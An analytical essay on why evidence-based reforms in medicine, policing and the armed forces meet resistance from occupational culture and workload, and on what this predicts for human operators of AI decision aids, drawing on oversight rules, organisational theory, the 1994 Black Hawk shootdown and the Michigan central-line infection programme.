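# Why evidence-based reforms fail against occupational culture, and what this predicts for AI decision aids

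## Evidence-based reform, occupational culture and official guidance

An evidence-based reform is a tool or procedure that an organisation adopts because research found that it improves results. Examples include surgical checklists in hospitals, police patrols sent to the few street corners where crime clusters, and changes to how army medics treat bleeding soldiers. Yet the people expected to carry out these reforms often ignore them or apply them in ways nobody planned. A common explanation is occupational culture, meaning the beliefs, habits and loyalties that people in one line of work learn from each other on the job. Other possible explanations are that the tool is weak, staff have no time for it, the organisation rewards something else, or managers introduced it badly.

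The same problem now arises with AI decision aids. A decision aid is a system that gives a person a score, alert, match, draft or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. The operator is the person who receives the output and acts on it. Under official guidance (the law, policy, manual or training that covers the tool), operators are usually supposed to check the output and treat it as one input among several. Whether they will do so depends partly on the AI, but also on how police officers, clinicians and soldiers treat tools introduced from outside their occupations, on which there are decades of evidence.

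### From medicine to policing and the armed forces

The evidence-based movement began in medicine. In *Effectiveness and Efficiency* (1972), the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane complained that many routine treatments had never been tested in a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance. Twenty years later, a working group led by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada presented "evidence-based medicine" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* as a new way to teach doctors. The group wanted doctors to rely less on intuition and unsystematic experience and more on published clinical research. From the start, then, reformers challenged craft knowledge, the judgment that people gain from experience of particular places, patients or missions. Senior practitioners owe much of their standing among colleagues to this knowledge.

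The American criminologist Lawrence Sherman brought the idea to policing in a 1998 lecture. Tighter budgets, closer public scrutiny and new partnerships with universities gave police forces reasons to listen. *Evidence-based policing* (Cherney, Antrobus and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme as one in which police should both use academic research and test their own tactics, through randomised trials and other methods. It also quotes Sherman's 2015 verdict that the programme's supporters "must swim against a tide of indifference or resistance".

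Their survey covered two Australian forces, Western Australia and Queensland, whose leaders publicly back evidence-based policing. Of the officers who answered the question, 33 per cent had never used such research in a decision during the previous year, and 11 per cent had used it most of the time. Commissioned officers rated academic research as more useful than sergeants and constables did, so the idea seems to have reached senior officers well before it reached the front line. Only 18 per cent of the Western Australian force replied, and officers with no interest in research may well have been the most likely to ignore the email, so actual use could be lower.

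Armed forces came to evidence-based practice differently, through operational research. During the Second World War, British and American commanders employed scientists to work out from operational records how deep to set depth charges and how large to make convoys. Military medicine later adopted the methods of civilian medicine. The Tactical Combat Casualty Care guidelines, first published in 1996, drew on records of how soldiers had died in earlier wars and brought the tourniquet back into ordinary use. Commanders can seldom run randomised trials in combat, so much of the evidence behind military tools comes from exercises, simulations and casualty records. Soldiers can reasonably question whether that evidence will apply to the next war.

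By the early 2000s, health researchers had accepted that publishing a finding did little to change practice. Implementation science, the study of how proven practices do or do not become routine, developed in response and has had its own journal since 2006. Its researchers treat the value of a practice as largely settled and ask who adopted it, whether they kept it up after the project team left, and how closely they followed the reform as designed, which is called fidelity. They also run trials that compare ways of introducing a practice, such as training alone against training with regular feedback.

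### What marks the three occupations

Patrol officers work alone or in pairs, out of their supervisors' sight, and have the discretion to decide on the spot whom to stop, whom to arrest and what to let go. A sergeant mostly learns what happened from the officer's own report. Officers depend on each other for help in danger, so loyalty to peers is partly a matter of safety, and criticising a colleague's methods is risky. They also value experience highly. In the survey by Cherney and colleagues, half agreed that their colleagues' opinions and experience were more useful to them than research. Sixty-one per cent agreed that new ideas from the executive were often fads, after which practice would return to normal. But 86 per cent were very or extremely willing to try a new tactic on a current problem, which suggests that their doubts were less about change itself than about who had proposed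 it and whether it would last.

Doctors have considerable autonomy. Each holds a personal licence, answers personally for the patient, and belongs to a profession that trains its own members and judges their errors. Clinical guidelines usually leave room for departures because patients differ from the people in the trials, so a doctor who sets a guideline aside may be using it as its writers intended. Medicine is also steeply hierarchical, and junior doctors learn what is normal on a ward by watching the consultant. Nurses often operate tools whose output only a doctor can act on, so the person who sees an alert may not be the one who can decide to ignore it.

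Military hierarchy has the force of law, and an order can put a new tool into every unit within weeks, which no hospital or police chief can match. But Western armies also teach mission command, a doctrine in which the commander states the aim and leaves much of the method to subordinates. Soldiers live with the small group they fight beside, and a unit arriving in a theatre of war picks up working habits from the one it replaces. If the commander trusts a tool, a junior officer who rejects its output may in effect contradict the commander.

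### Tool failure and implementation failure

When a reform disappoints, the cause is either tool failure, meaning that staff carried it out and it had no effect, or implementation failure, meaning that it had no effect because they did not carry it out as designed. The results alone are often not enough to tell the two apart, as an invented example shows.

A hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, and 1,000 of them suffer some avoidable harm. A new checklist prevents 20 per cent of that harm when staff use it as designed, so perfect use would bring the number down to 800. Suppose staff use it as designed for a quarter of patients, and that it does nothing for the rest. Among that quarter, 250 patients would have come to harm, and the checklist spares 50 of them. The yearly total falls from 1,000 to 950:

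observed cut = cut under full use × share of cases with use as designed = 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

A weak checklist that prevents only 5 per cent of harm, but that everyone uses perfectly, also leaves 950 patients harmed. An evaluator who counts only harmed patients cannot tell which checklist the hospital has, and may miss the effect entirely. The number of patients needed to detect an effect grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a 5 per cent cut takes about sixteen times as many patients as detecting a 20 per cent cut. If evaluators plan a trial around the larger figure, they will probably conclude that the checklist failed.

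The multiplication is also correct only if the quarter of patients who got the checklist had the same risk of harm as the rest. But fidelity can be low because nurses use good judgment and keep the checklist for the patients who worry them most. If those patients account for half of all harm, the same level of use prevents 100 cases, a cut of 10 per cent.

Measuring fidelity shows that staff departed from a reform's design but not why, so it can't establish that culture defeated the reform. If a checklist takes twenty minutes and nurses have only five to spare, fidelity will be low whatever the nurses believe. Whether people call this an implementation failure or a badly designed tool tends to determine who gets blamed.

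### Six ways practice departs from guidance

The table applies six departures to one invented decision aid, an alert that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Departure | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Does not use the tool | A doctor dismisses every alert unread |
| Ritual compliance | Completes the required form or step without doing the work it stands for | A nurse ticks "patient reassessed" without leaving the desk |
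| Selective use | Uses the tool in some cases only, on grounds the guidance does not give | A team acts on alerts only for patients it was already worried about |
| Repurposing | Uses the tool for an end that its designers or the guidance did not intend | A ward manager counts alerts to argue for more staff |
| Over-reliance | Gives the output more weight than the guidance allows | A doctor sends a feverish patient home because no alert sounded |
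| Unapproved use | Uses a tool that the organisation has not authorised for the task | A junior doctor pastes the patient's notes into a public chatbot |

Psychologists have named two errors that overlap with these. Automation bias is following an aid's output when it is wrong and the operator could have checked it, or missing a problem because the aid raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an output even though it is right or the aid is more reliable than the alternative. Both definitions depend on how good the aid is, so a doctor who dismisses alerts from a system that is nearly always wrong is responding reasonably to its record, not showing algorithm aversion.

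An override, a decision that goes against the aid's output, does not in itself depart from the guidance. Most guidance explicitly allows operators to override the aid, and some depends on their doing so. This makes the records hard to interpret. Refusal is easy to see in a log of dismissed alerts, but ritual compliance produces a perfect set of completed forms, and over-reliance produces a high rate of agreement between the operator and the aid. The same rate would appear if the aid were right and the operator had checked.

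The departures can also occur together. A detective who signs off a required review without doing it, and then arrests the person the software picked out, has complied with the check only as a ritual and has over-relied on the match.

### What guidance on AI decision aids asks of operators

#### Police: a face match as a lead

*Facial Recognition* (2026) is the New York City Police Department's policy on software that compares a face from a crime scene image with the department's arrest and parole photographs. The department revised it on 4 February 2026 to comply with an amended city law on surveillance technology. A detective submits the image with a case number. A specially trained investigator confirms that the request has an authorised purpose and runs the search, which returns a pool of candidates. The investigator compares their faces with the image by eye, feature by feature, while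 the detective runs a background check. Other trained investigators then review the chosen candidate, and a supervisor decides whether to give final approval.

The result is still "an investigative lead only". It does not by itself justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant, and the report in the case file must include a notice to that effect. The detective must find corroborating evidence before making an arrest. Misuse can lead to disciplinary and possibly criminal penalties. The department also forbids searches against photographs from outside its own collection unless three senior officials approve the particular case.

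These rules have more layers of protection than most against over-reliance and unapproved use. They rest on the assumptions that detectives have hours to spend on further enquiries, that training can make investigators good at comparing unfamiliar faces, and that a colleague's review is a real second opinion. The assumption about motive looks the weakest, because the detective who must corroborate the match also wants the case solved and already knows whose face the software produced. The policy does not spell out what counts as corroboration. The NYPD states that it has never arrested anyone solely on a face recognition result, but that does not show how much the match counted in arrests where there was only a little other evidence.

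#### Defence: human judgment over force

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoDD 3000.09, 2023) requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, pointed out that neither the 2012 original nor the 2023 revision explains what levels are appropriate.

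The directive is more specific about the conditions for judgment. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Department of Defense also requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise this judgment, and to review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits under realistic conditions. Commanders in the field must use each system in line with its design, testing and approval, which in effect bars them from repurposing it.

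Much of this falls on designers and trainers, and the operator's part depends on what they deliver. The directive assumes that operators will have time to exercise judgment. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asserts that human operators will not be able to keep up with the data volume and decision tempo of future drone warfare. CSIS favours more autonomy, so this premise helps its case, but if it is even half right, an operator could be fully certified and still have no chance to exercise judgment. The directive also assumes that the motivation to take care will survive the pressure to strike first.

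It is also unclear whether the directive covers a program that ranks targets on a staff officer's screen, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include command software that can select and engage targets without an operator. That change would still not settle how closely an officer should scrutinize software that only recommends targets.

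The text is due to change. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, gave January 2023 as the latest revision. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It also ordered a training curriculum on what AI systems can and cannot do. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable at every level, but it also tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to adoption. An officer who reads it will find support both for checking AI carefully and for using it without delay.

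#### Health care: a recommendation the clinician can review

The central text in American health care is a clause of the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 that exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that its maker does not intend them to "rely primarily" on it when diagnosing or treating a patient.

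The clause is written for a clinician who has the time to examine the reasoning behind a recommendation, the knowledge to find fault with it, and enough doubt to look. But it binds the software's maker, so a tired doctor who accepts fifty recommendations in a row without reviewing any of them does not breach it, because the software made review possible.

#### The European Union's oversight duty

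The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further by addressing how operators think. For systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in policing and health care, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The design must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in camera footage, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift that requirement for the police. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military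 purposes.

The addition of authority is useful because a nurse or constable who is formally allowed to override a system may not dare to. The drafters seem to have assumed that people who know about automation bias can resist it. They also seem to have assumed that employers will give staff enough time to reconsider, since the Act sets no minimum time for a review. These requirements are not yet binding. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety law already covers.

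## Theories of why practitioners refuse or reshape a tool

These rules are based on the assumption that a trained operator with the authority to question an output will do so when the case calls for it. Sociologists and organisation researchers have spent half a century explaining why people at work so often do something else. Some blame a shortage of time, while others blame the organisation's need to look modern, a profession's control over its own judgments, or the gradual weakening of rules. The choice between these theories matters in practice, because a hospital that retrains its nurses when the problem is staffing will waste its money.

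### Too many cases and too little time

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is about schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and other agencies whose workers have wide discretion in handing out benefits and punishments. Lipsky contrasted these workers with a drill sergeant, who can get recruits to march in step without knowing anything about them. A constable or welfare officer has to respond to each person individually, but has far more people to deal with than the day allows.

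Lipsky thought that workers cope by inventing shortcuts. They sort people into familiar types, ration their attention, and save their effort for the cases most likely to go well. Newcomers learn these shortcuts from colleagues, and the shortcuts become the policy the public experiences, even where they differ from the manual. A new tool has to fit in with these shortcuts. If it speeds up the sorting, workers will probably adopt it, perhaps to justify turning people away faster. If it adds a step, they will trim the step, even if they believe in the tool.

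Lipsky's theory of front-line behaviour, the best known, relies very little on culture. Chang and Brewer (2022) point out that he traced discretion to the dilemmas of the job rather than to workers' own values and preferences. Persuading staff should therefore achieve little, and giving them more time should achieve more. But Lipsky doubted that even extra time would help much, because he expected a better service to attract more demand until the queue was as long as before.

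### Adoption for appearance

Sometimes the departure from a reform begins with management. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them. A hospital or police force that looks well run to funders, regulators and the public gains legitimacy and money, and is more likely to survive. But these structures may get in the way of the daily work. Managers then keep the structures but let staff carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers also inspect the work less closely, since close inspection would expose the gap between the formal structure and what staff do.

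Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis alert after a public scandal. It writes a policy, appoints a lead clinician and reports how many staff have completed the training, but nobody measures whether patients get antibiotics sooner. A nurse who ticks "patient reassessed" without leaving the desk still meets the hospital's measures. Management has created the conditions for this ritual compliance, perhaps unintentionally, even though it looks like defiance by front-line staff.

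Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, discusses decoupling, the claim that organisations' practices can differ from their formal policies, alongside the claim that organisations facing the same expectations grow to resemble each other. If both are right, two police forces could have identical policies on a tool but use it quite differently, and an evaluator who compared the policies would learn almost nothing about how officers use it. The gap between policy and practice should be widest where the pressure to adopt came from outside and supervisors can't easily see the work, both of which are broadly true of police patrol. Decoupling isn't always bad, since patients may be better off if a ward ignores a poor tool that a regulator insists on.

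### Control of professional judgment

In *Profession of Medicine* (1970), the sociologist Eliot Freidson argued that control over the technical content of its work sets a profession apart. Outsiders may decide what doctors earn, but only other doctors can decide whether a diagnosis was sound. Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), added that occupations compete for the accepted right to handle a kind of problem, and that their hold is weakest where someone has reduced the task to a rule anybody could follow. Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, treatment, and the inference that connects them when the connection isn't obvious. The inference is the hardest part to hand over to a cheaper worker or a machine.

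This theory therefore predicts that doctors will welcome a tool that takes measurements or does paperwork and resist one that recommends treatments, even if the two are equally accurate. It also predicts that they will accept a recommendation more readily from their own specialist society than from hospital managers. Freidson later complicated the second prediction, because he saw medicine dividing into an elite of researchers and administrators who write the standards and ordinary practitioners who have to follow them. A family doctor may therefore regard a guideline written by professors as another order from above.

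The theory fits constables and soldiers less well, because they take orders and have no licence that keeps others out of their work. It is also less useful for separating motives, since the log entry is the same whether a doctor overrides an aid to protect the profession's standing or because the patient is unusual.

### Different ideas of what the tool is for

A reform can also fail when nobody is defending anything. *Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993) defines a technological frame as the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people use to understand a technology at work. People form a frame as they try to make sense of a new system. Those who work closely together come to share the frame and soon stop noticing it, and it then shapes how they use the system.

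Frames are congruent when different groups think about the same aspects of a technology and expect similar things of them. When the frames of managers, developers and users are incongruent, Orlikowski and Gash expect conflict and disappointing use. One of them had watched design sessions in which staff thought they were discussing small changes to their existing system, while the consultants thought their job was to build a new one around a redesigned work process. Communication broke down, users stopped taking part, and the organisation eventually suspended the project. A frame can also be inconsistent within a group, as when members all praise a new conferencing system but each expects somebody else to type in the comments, so people's approval of a tool does not reliably predict whether they will use it.

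Orlikowski and Gash distinguish frames from subcultures, which also include a group's rules, rituals and customary practices. Frames, the narrower idea, are easier to test. A researcher can ask managers, developers and nurses before the launch what they think an alert is for, then see whether the wards with the widest disagreement have the most trouble. Asking afterwards is much less informative, because staff who have used a bad tool for six months will have a low opinion of it.

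Carl May and Tracy Finch, who study health services, ask what work people must do before a new practice becomes routine. According to *Understanding implementation context and social processes through integrating Normalization Process Theory*, May and colleagues first drew generalisations from earlier healthcare studies, then expanded them into a theory with four mechanisms. Coherence means that staff understand how the new practice differs from the old one and why it is worth having. Cognitive participation is their commitment to it, and collective action is the work of doing it with the people and equipment available. In reflexive monitoring, they judge how the practice is going and adjust it. Staff on a ward might understand a sepsis alert and want it to work, but still fail at collective action because nobody is free to go to the bedside.

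Researchers who use the theory differ on how strict it is. *A theory-based analysis of the implementation of online asynchronous telemedicine platforms* treats all four mechanisms as necessary, so a practice should not become routine if any one is missing. In *Validation of the German Normalisation Process Theory Measure G-NoMAD*, the mechanisms "promote or inhibit" implementation, a weaker claim that is harder to refute. After a failure, a researcher can nearly always find one mechanism that looks weak, so the theory is probably more useful as a checklist before a launch than as an explanation afterwards.

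### Practical drift and the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

All these theories concern how people receive a new tool. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, described how people stop following rules they once followed. He called this practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write rules for the worst case. On ordinary days, following them takes effort and nothing goes wrong, so each unit drops the parts that don't suit its own job. Newcomers learn the trimmed version as normal. Every unit still assumes that the others follow the original rules, which does no harm until their safety depends on it.

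Snook studied the loss of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, during an operation to protect Kurdish refugees. Air Force fighters were supposed to sweep the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered. Commanders had exempted the helicopters, which made frequent trips to a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. About an hour after the helicopters went in, two F-15 pilots picked up slow radar contacts and queried them electronically, but got no steady friendly reply. They reported the contacts twice to the controllers on an AWACS radar aircraft, who did not mention any friendly helicopters. Each pilot made one pass lasting a few seconds, and the lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. The fighters shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard.

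Several habits fit Snook's account. AWACS controllers normally handed each aircraft over from the route controller to the zone controller, but they didn't do this for helicopters. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, suggest that crews had dropped the handover as inefficient because helicopters usually stayed close to the border. This seemed safe until the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. The Air Force also knew that training in the United States had fallen behind practice in Iraq, so it sent experienced staff on each new crew's first flight to explain how the work was done in practice. On the day of the shootdown, one was taking a break in the galley and the other was napping.

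But Leveson and colleagues also found that nobody had ever established a procedure for handing over helicopters. If so, the crews were improvising without a rule rather than drifting away from one, and the responsibility lies with the people who should have written it. Leveson and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the command structure. Army helicopters and Air Force jets had separate chains of command that met only near the top, and the operation had abolished the post that coordinated them. Controllers skipped the handover even when they sat side by side, so Leveson and colleagues also reject Snook's explanation that it was missed because a broken computer terminal kept the two controllers from sitting together. This correction probably helps Snook's larger theory, since it attributes the missed handover to habit rather than a chance breakdown.

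The helicopters were also using the wrong identification code. Other Black Hawk pilots said that they routinely used it inside the zone and that no one had ever corrected them. This drift may not have caused the 26 deaths. The president of the Air Force's investigation board blamed the code for the missing reply, but GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, rejected that conclusion. Given the settings the fighter pilots described, their equipment should have shown a reply whatever the code, and nobody has established why it did not.

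Drift explains the pilots' haste less well. A written order required them to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to a command officer on the AWACS, and they did not. GAO found that the operations director had restated this rule only about a week earlier, after F-15 pilots at first ignored the command officer's instruction to break off an attack. An adviser to the investigation board did say that such calls "may not have been common practice" by then, which would fit drift. Officials blamed poor discipline and rivalry with the F-16 squadrons, which had scored the operation's only kill and were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. These witnesses had interests of their own. The task force commander, who stressed the rivalry, received a letter of admonition over the shootdown, and the pilots gave evidence while facing possible charges of negligent homicide.

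### Is "culture" an explanation?

When people blame culture, they have in mind things like a rivalry between squadrons. But they often infer the culture from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Officers ignore a tool, so an observer concludes that they have a culture of resistance, then cites that culture to explain why they ignored the tool. Used this way, "culture" is a label for whatever the observer can't otherwise explain, and the argument can't be disproved because any refusal will seem to confirm it.

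Researchers on policing have also disputed that there is a single police culture. Janet Chan, who studied attempts to reform the police in New South Wales in the 1990s, objected to treating officers as passive carriers of a uniform culture. In Chan's account, officers actively interpret their circumstances, including the law, the force's politics and the people they police, so reformers who try to change attitudes alone should expect to fail. Eugene Paoline (2004) surveyed patrol officers in two American cities and sorted them by their attitudes into seven groups, some close to the stereotype of the cynical crime-fighter and others far from it. Steve Herbert observed officers at work and tried to divide police culture into more specific parts, called "normative orders".

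P. A. J. Waddington (1999) raised a more basic objection, about the evidence itself. Much of what researchers know about police culture comes from talk in canteens and patrol cars, and Waddington argued that this talk corresponds poorly to what officers do on the street. Officers tell stories of danger and contempt partly to make sense of work that is often dull or demeaning. If Waddington is right, a constable who calls a new risk score rubbish may still fill it in carefully, and one who praises it may not, so a survey of attitudes can't settle how officers use the score.

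Structural barriers could be the main reason practitioners refuse or reshape a tool. An officer who answers calls for a whole shift has no time to patrol the street corner on the map. If promotion depends on arrests, a tactic that prevents crime without producing arrests hurts an officer's career. Lum and Koper, in *Translational Criminology*, raise as a research question whether changing rewards and incentives would be a more effective and cheaper way to get police to act on evidence. Anyone who says that culture defeated a reform should be asked the same question.

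Officers may also have good reason to resist. In "Research for the Front Lines" (2008), David Thacher argued that police research mainly serves managers. It evaluates the programmes and deployments that a chief chooses between, but offers much less to an officer deciding how to handle a domestic dispute, where keeping the peace, respecting the wishes of the people involved and enforcing the law may conflict. Officers who ignore such research aren't rejecting evidence about their own problems. In the Australian survey by Cherney and colleagues, academic research appealed more to senior officers, which fits this argument. On Thacher's view, resistance should be weakest where a tool helps the person using it, as a tourniquet helps a medic.

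Culture may still explain differences that structure can't. Two wards or two police shifts can have the same staffing, software and targets and still use a tool very differently. To show that culture is the cause, a researcher would have to measure the groups' beliefs before the tool arrives, predict which group will resist, and check that the difference remains when both have enough time. Evidence that new recruits pick up the habit after joining would strengthen the case. Structural causes can also become cultural, as when a shortcut adopted to cope with a long queue persists as "how we do it here" after the queue has gone.

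### What a mistake costs the operator

A simple model, offered here as an illustration with invented figures, shows how far incentives alone can go. An operator and an aid disagree on a yes-or-no call, so exactly one of them is right. The aid is right with probability q. If the operator follows the aid and it is wrong, the mistake costs the operator F, which might include a reprimand, a lawsuit or the scorn of colleagues. If the operator overrides the aid and the aid was right, the cost is O. The expected cost of following is (1 − q) × F and the expected cost of overriding is q × O, so the operator does better by following when

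q > F / (F + O)

Suppose that colleagues despise anyone who lets a machine make the decision, so that F is 3 and O is 1. The operator should then follow the aid only if it is right in more than 75 per cent of disagreements. Suppose instead that every override needs a written justification and the commander trusts the system, so that F is 1 and O is 3. The operator should then follow the aid if it is right in more than 25 per cent of disagreements, even if it is wrong in most of them. The same operator using the same software could therefore appear to show algorithm aversion in the first unit and automation bias in the second.

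The aid's accuracy when it disagrees with the operator, q, is easily confused with its overall accuracy. Suppose that in 100 cases both are right in 80, both are wrong in 5, only the aid is right in 10, and only the operator is right in 5. The aid is right 90 times and the operator 85, but the aid is right in only 10 of the 15 disagreements, so q is two-thirds. If the operator's penalty is 3 for each mistake made by following the aid (F) and 1 for each mistake made by overriding it (O), always following the aid in those disagreements would produce 5 mistakes and a total penalty of 15. Always overriding it would produce 10 mistakes and a total penalty of 10. The operator is therefore penalized less for overriding the aid, even though doing so doubles the number of mistakes in those 15 cases.

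The people who write guidance count the harm to everyone. If a wrong call does the same damage whoever made it, their threshold is 50 per cent, and they would want the operator to follow the aid in all 15 disagreements. The threshold moves if one error is worse than the other, as when a missed case of sepsis does more harm than a false alarm. Guidance writers will see the operator's refusals as irrational resistance, while the operator sees them as an obvious precaution. Culture can enter the model through F and O, because losing the respect of colleagues is one of the consequences of a mistake. But lawsuits and promotion rules enter the same way, and the arithmetic is the same whichever of them sets the figures.

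Deciding whether to check an output involves a similar sum. If a check would catch any error, a self-interested operator checks only when

chance of error × chance of being blamed × penalty > cost of checking

Suppose the aid is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, the operator would be blamed for a quarter of those errors, and each time the penalty would be as bad as losing 500 minutes of work. The expected penalty is 0.04 × 0.25 × 500 = 5 minutes per case. A proper check takes 10 minutes, so the operator skips it. But if each error does harm worth 1,000 minutes to the patient and everyone else, the expected harm is 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 minutes per case, so the guidance writer requires a check every time. Halving the aid's error rate would give the operator even less reason to check, because the expected penalty would fall to 2.5 minutes. The expected harm would still be 20 minutes, twice the time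 a check takes.

Raising the penalty may not produce more checking. If a signature on the review form makes blame less likely, signing without looking is the easiest protection available, which results in ritual compliance. A heavier penalty for following a wrong output also raises F, which pushes operators to override good advice.

Guidance writers can also miscalculate by counting the harm from errors in full but leaving out the operator's time, which on a busy ward is taken from other patients. If spending ten minutes checking one patient's output delays the next patient's treatment, and the delay does harm worth 50 minutes, that harm outweighs the 40 minutes the check saves the public. A nurse who skips the check out of self-interest then does what guidance writers would have advised if they had complete figures.

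## Observation in hospitals

Each of these theories implies something about what happens on a ward when a new tool arrives. Ethnographers test such claims by watching people at work for long periods and asking them to explain what they are doing. One of their fullest studies of an evidence-based reform concerns infections from central lines, the narrow tubes that intensive care staff put into a large vein to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can follow the tube into the blood. A programme in Michigan cut these infections sharply, and researchers observed wards in England during an attempt to repeat it there.

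### The Michigan programme

Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, report that these infections number about 80,000 a year in American intensive care units and cause up to 28,000 deaths. They asked units in Michigan to follow five procedures that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended. Doctors were to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin if possible, and remove any catheter the patient no longer needed.

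Since the advice was not new, the programme concentrated on getting doctors to follow it. Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, kept the supplies together on a cart, and used a checklist when a doctor inserted a line. Staff were to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in emergencies. The teams saw their infection counts every month and their rates every quarter. The units also adopted a broader safety culture programme, so the results can't show which part made the difference.

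Some of the obstacles were practical. At the launch, only 19 per cent of the hospitals included the antiseptic chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. The researchers wrote to chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 64 per cent had it on their central-line carts. In the other hospitals, even a doctor who accepted the evidence would have had to find chlorhexidine elsewhere.

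The 103 units that reported data came from hospitals with 85 per cent of Michigan's intensive care beds. They measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day). The mean rate fell from 7.7 before the programme to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The fall in the mean is the best-known figure, but a minority of units with very high rates had raised the starting mean, so a typical unit had much less to gain.

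Pronovost and colleagues had no comparison units, and 48 of the 103 intensive care units supplied no figures from before the programme. Infection rates fell at least as much, however, among the 53 that reported continuously from the start. Nobody observed doctors inserting lines, so how closely they followed the procedures is unknown. In *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues (2010) found a mean infection rate of 1.1 almost three years after the units had adopted the procedures. But an insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, had also been paying hospitals, first for submitting data and later for meeting infection-rate targets. Nobody measured how much the payments contributed to the low rate.

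### More than a checklist

*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) offered a social explanation for the fall in catheter infections and called it a myth that a simple checklist, which is cheap and easy to copy, was responsible, as popular accounts had claimed. Forty units signed up at first, and others asked to join as word spread, until staying out was probably no longer an option for most. Up to 500 people attended the residential workshops, where they exchanged advice on dealing with uncooperative colleagues. Speakers told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. The aim was to persuade staff that these infections, which many had regarded as a normal part of intensive care, were a preventable harm.

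The infection figures put pressure on the units as well. Each hospital could compare its own rate with the anonymised rates of the others, so a unit with a high rate could no longer claim that nobody did better. The programme also kept some sanctions in reserve. If a unit failed to send in its data, the programme's leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive and, if that did not work, asked the unit to withdraw. The leaders also told nurses to telephone them if a doctor insisted on inserting a line improperly. No nurse ever called, but some said they had used the threat to great effect. A few doctors called to complain that the programme was fomenting revolution among the nurses.

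Their complaint helps explain why the checklist may have mattered. A nurse who checks off each of a doctor's steps and can halt the procedure has authority that nurses do not normally have over doctors. A hospital that copies the list without giving its nurses this authority leaves out most of what may have made it work. Meyer and Rowan thought that pressure to look like other organisations leads to formal structures that have little effect on the actual work. In Michigan, a similar pressure seems to have led units to join a group whose members could see each other's results, which made it harder to pretend to comply.

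This explanation is plausible, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues worked it out after the programme, and nobody had done fieldwork while it was running. Their main evidence was the recollections of two of the five authors, Pronovost and Christine Goeschel, who had led the programme. The explanation does predict that a copy of the programme would achieve less if it kept the procedures and paperwork but lost the close contact between units and the sense of professional ownership.

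### The English replication

England began its own programme before controlled studies had tested the Michigan result. Those studies, published in 2011 and 2012, suggested the effect was probably real. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a randomised trial in other hospitals, where infections fell faster than the general trend. The English programme, Matching Michigan, ran from April 2009 to March 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units. Units joined in four successive groups, so evaluators could compare those already taking part with those still waiting.

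The infection rate in adult units fell by 60 per cent over the whole period, to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's 1.4. But the evaluators could not confidently attribute any of this fall to the programme. Infections were falling just as fast in units that had not yet joined, and each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after its training. Infections that patients picked up outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell just as fast.

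The procedures work and English staff were already adopting them, so neither tool failure nor implementation failure describes this result well. The Department of Health had made nearly the same set of procedures official policy in 2007, and hospitals had been reporting MRSA bloodstream infections to a national agency since 2001. The first English group started at 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, less than half Michigan's mean. In any given month almost two-thirds of units reported no infections, so many had little room to improve. The waiting units had also heard about the programme, and if that spurred them to improve, the comparison understates the programme's effect.

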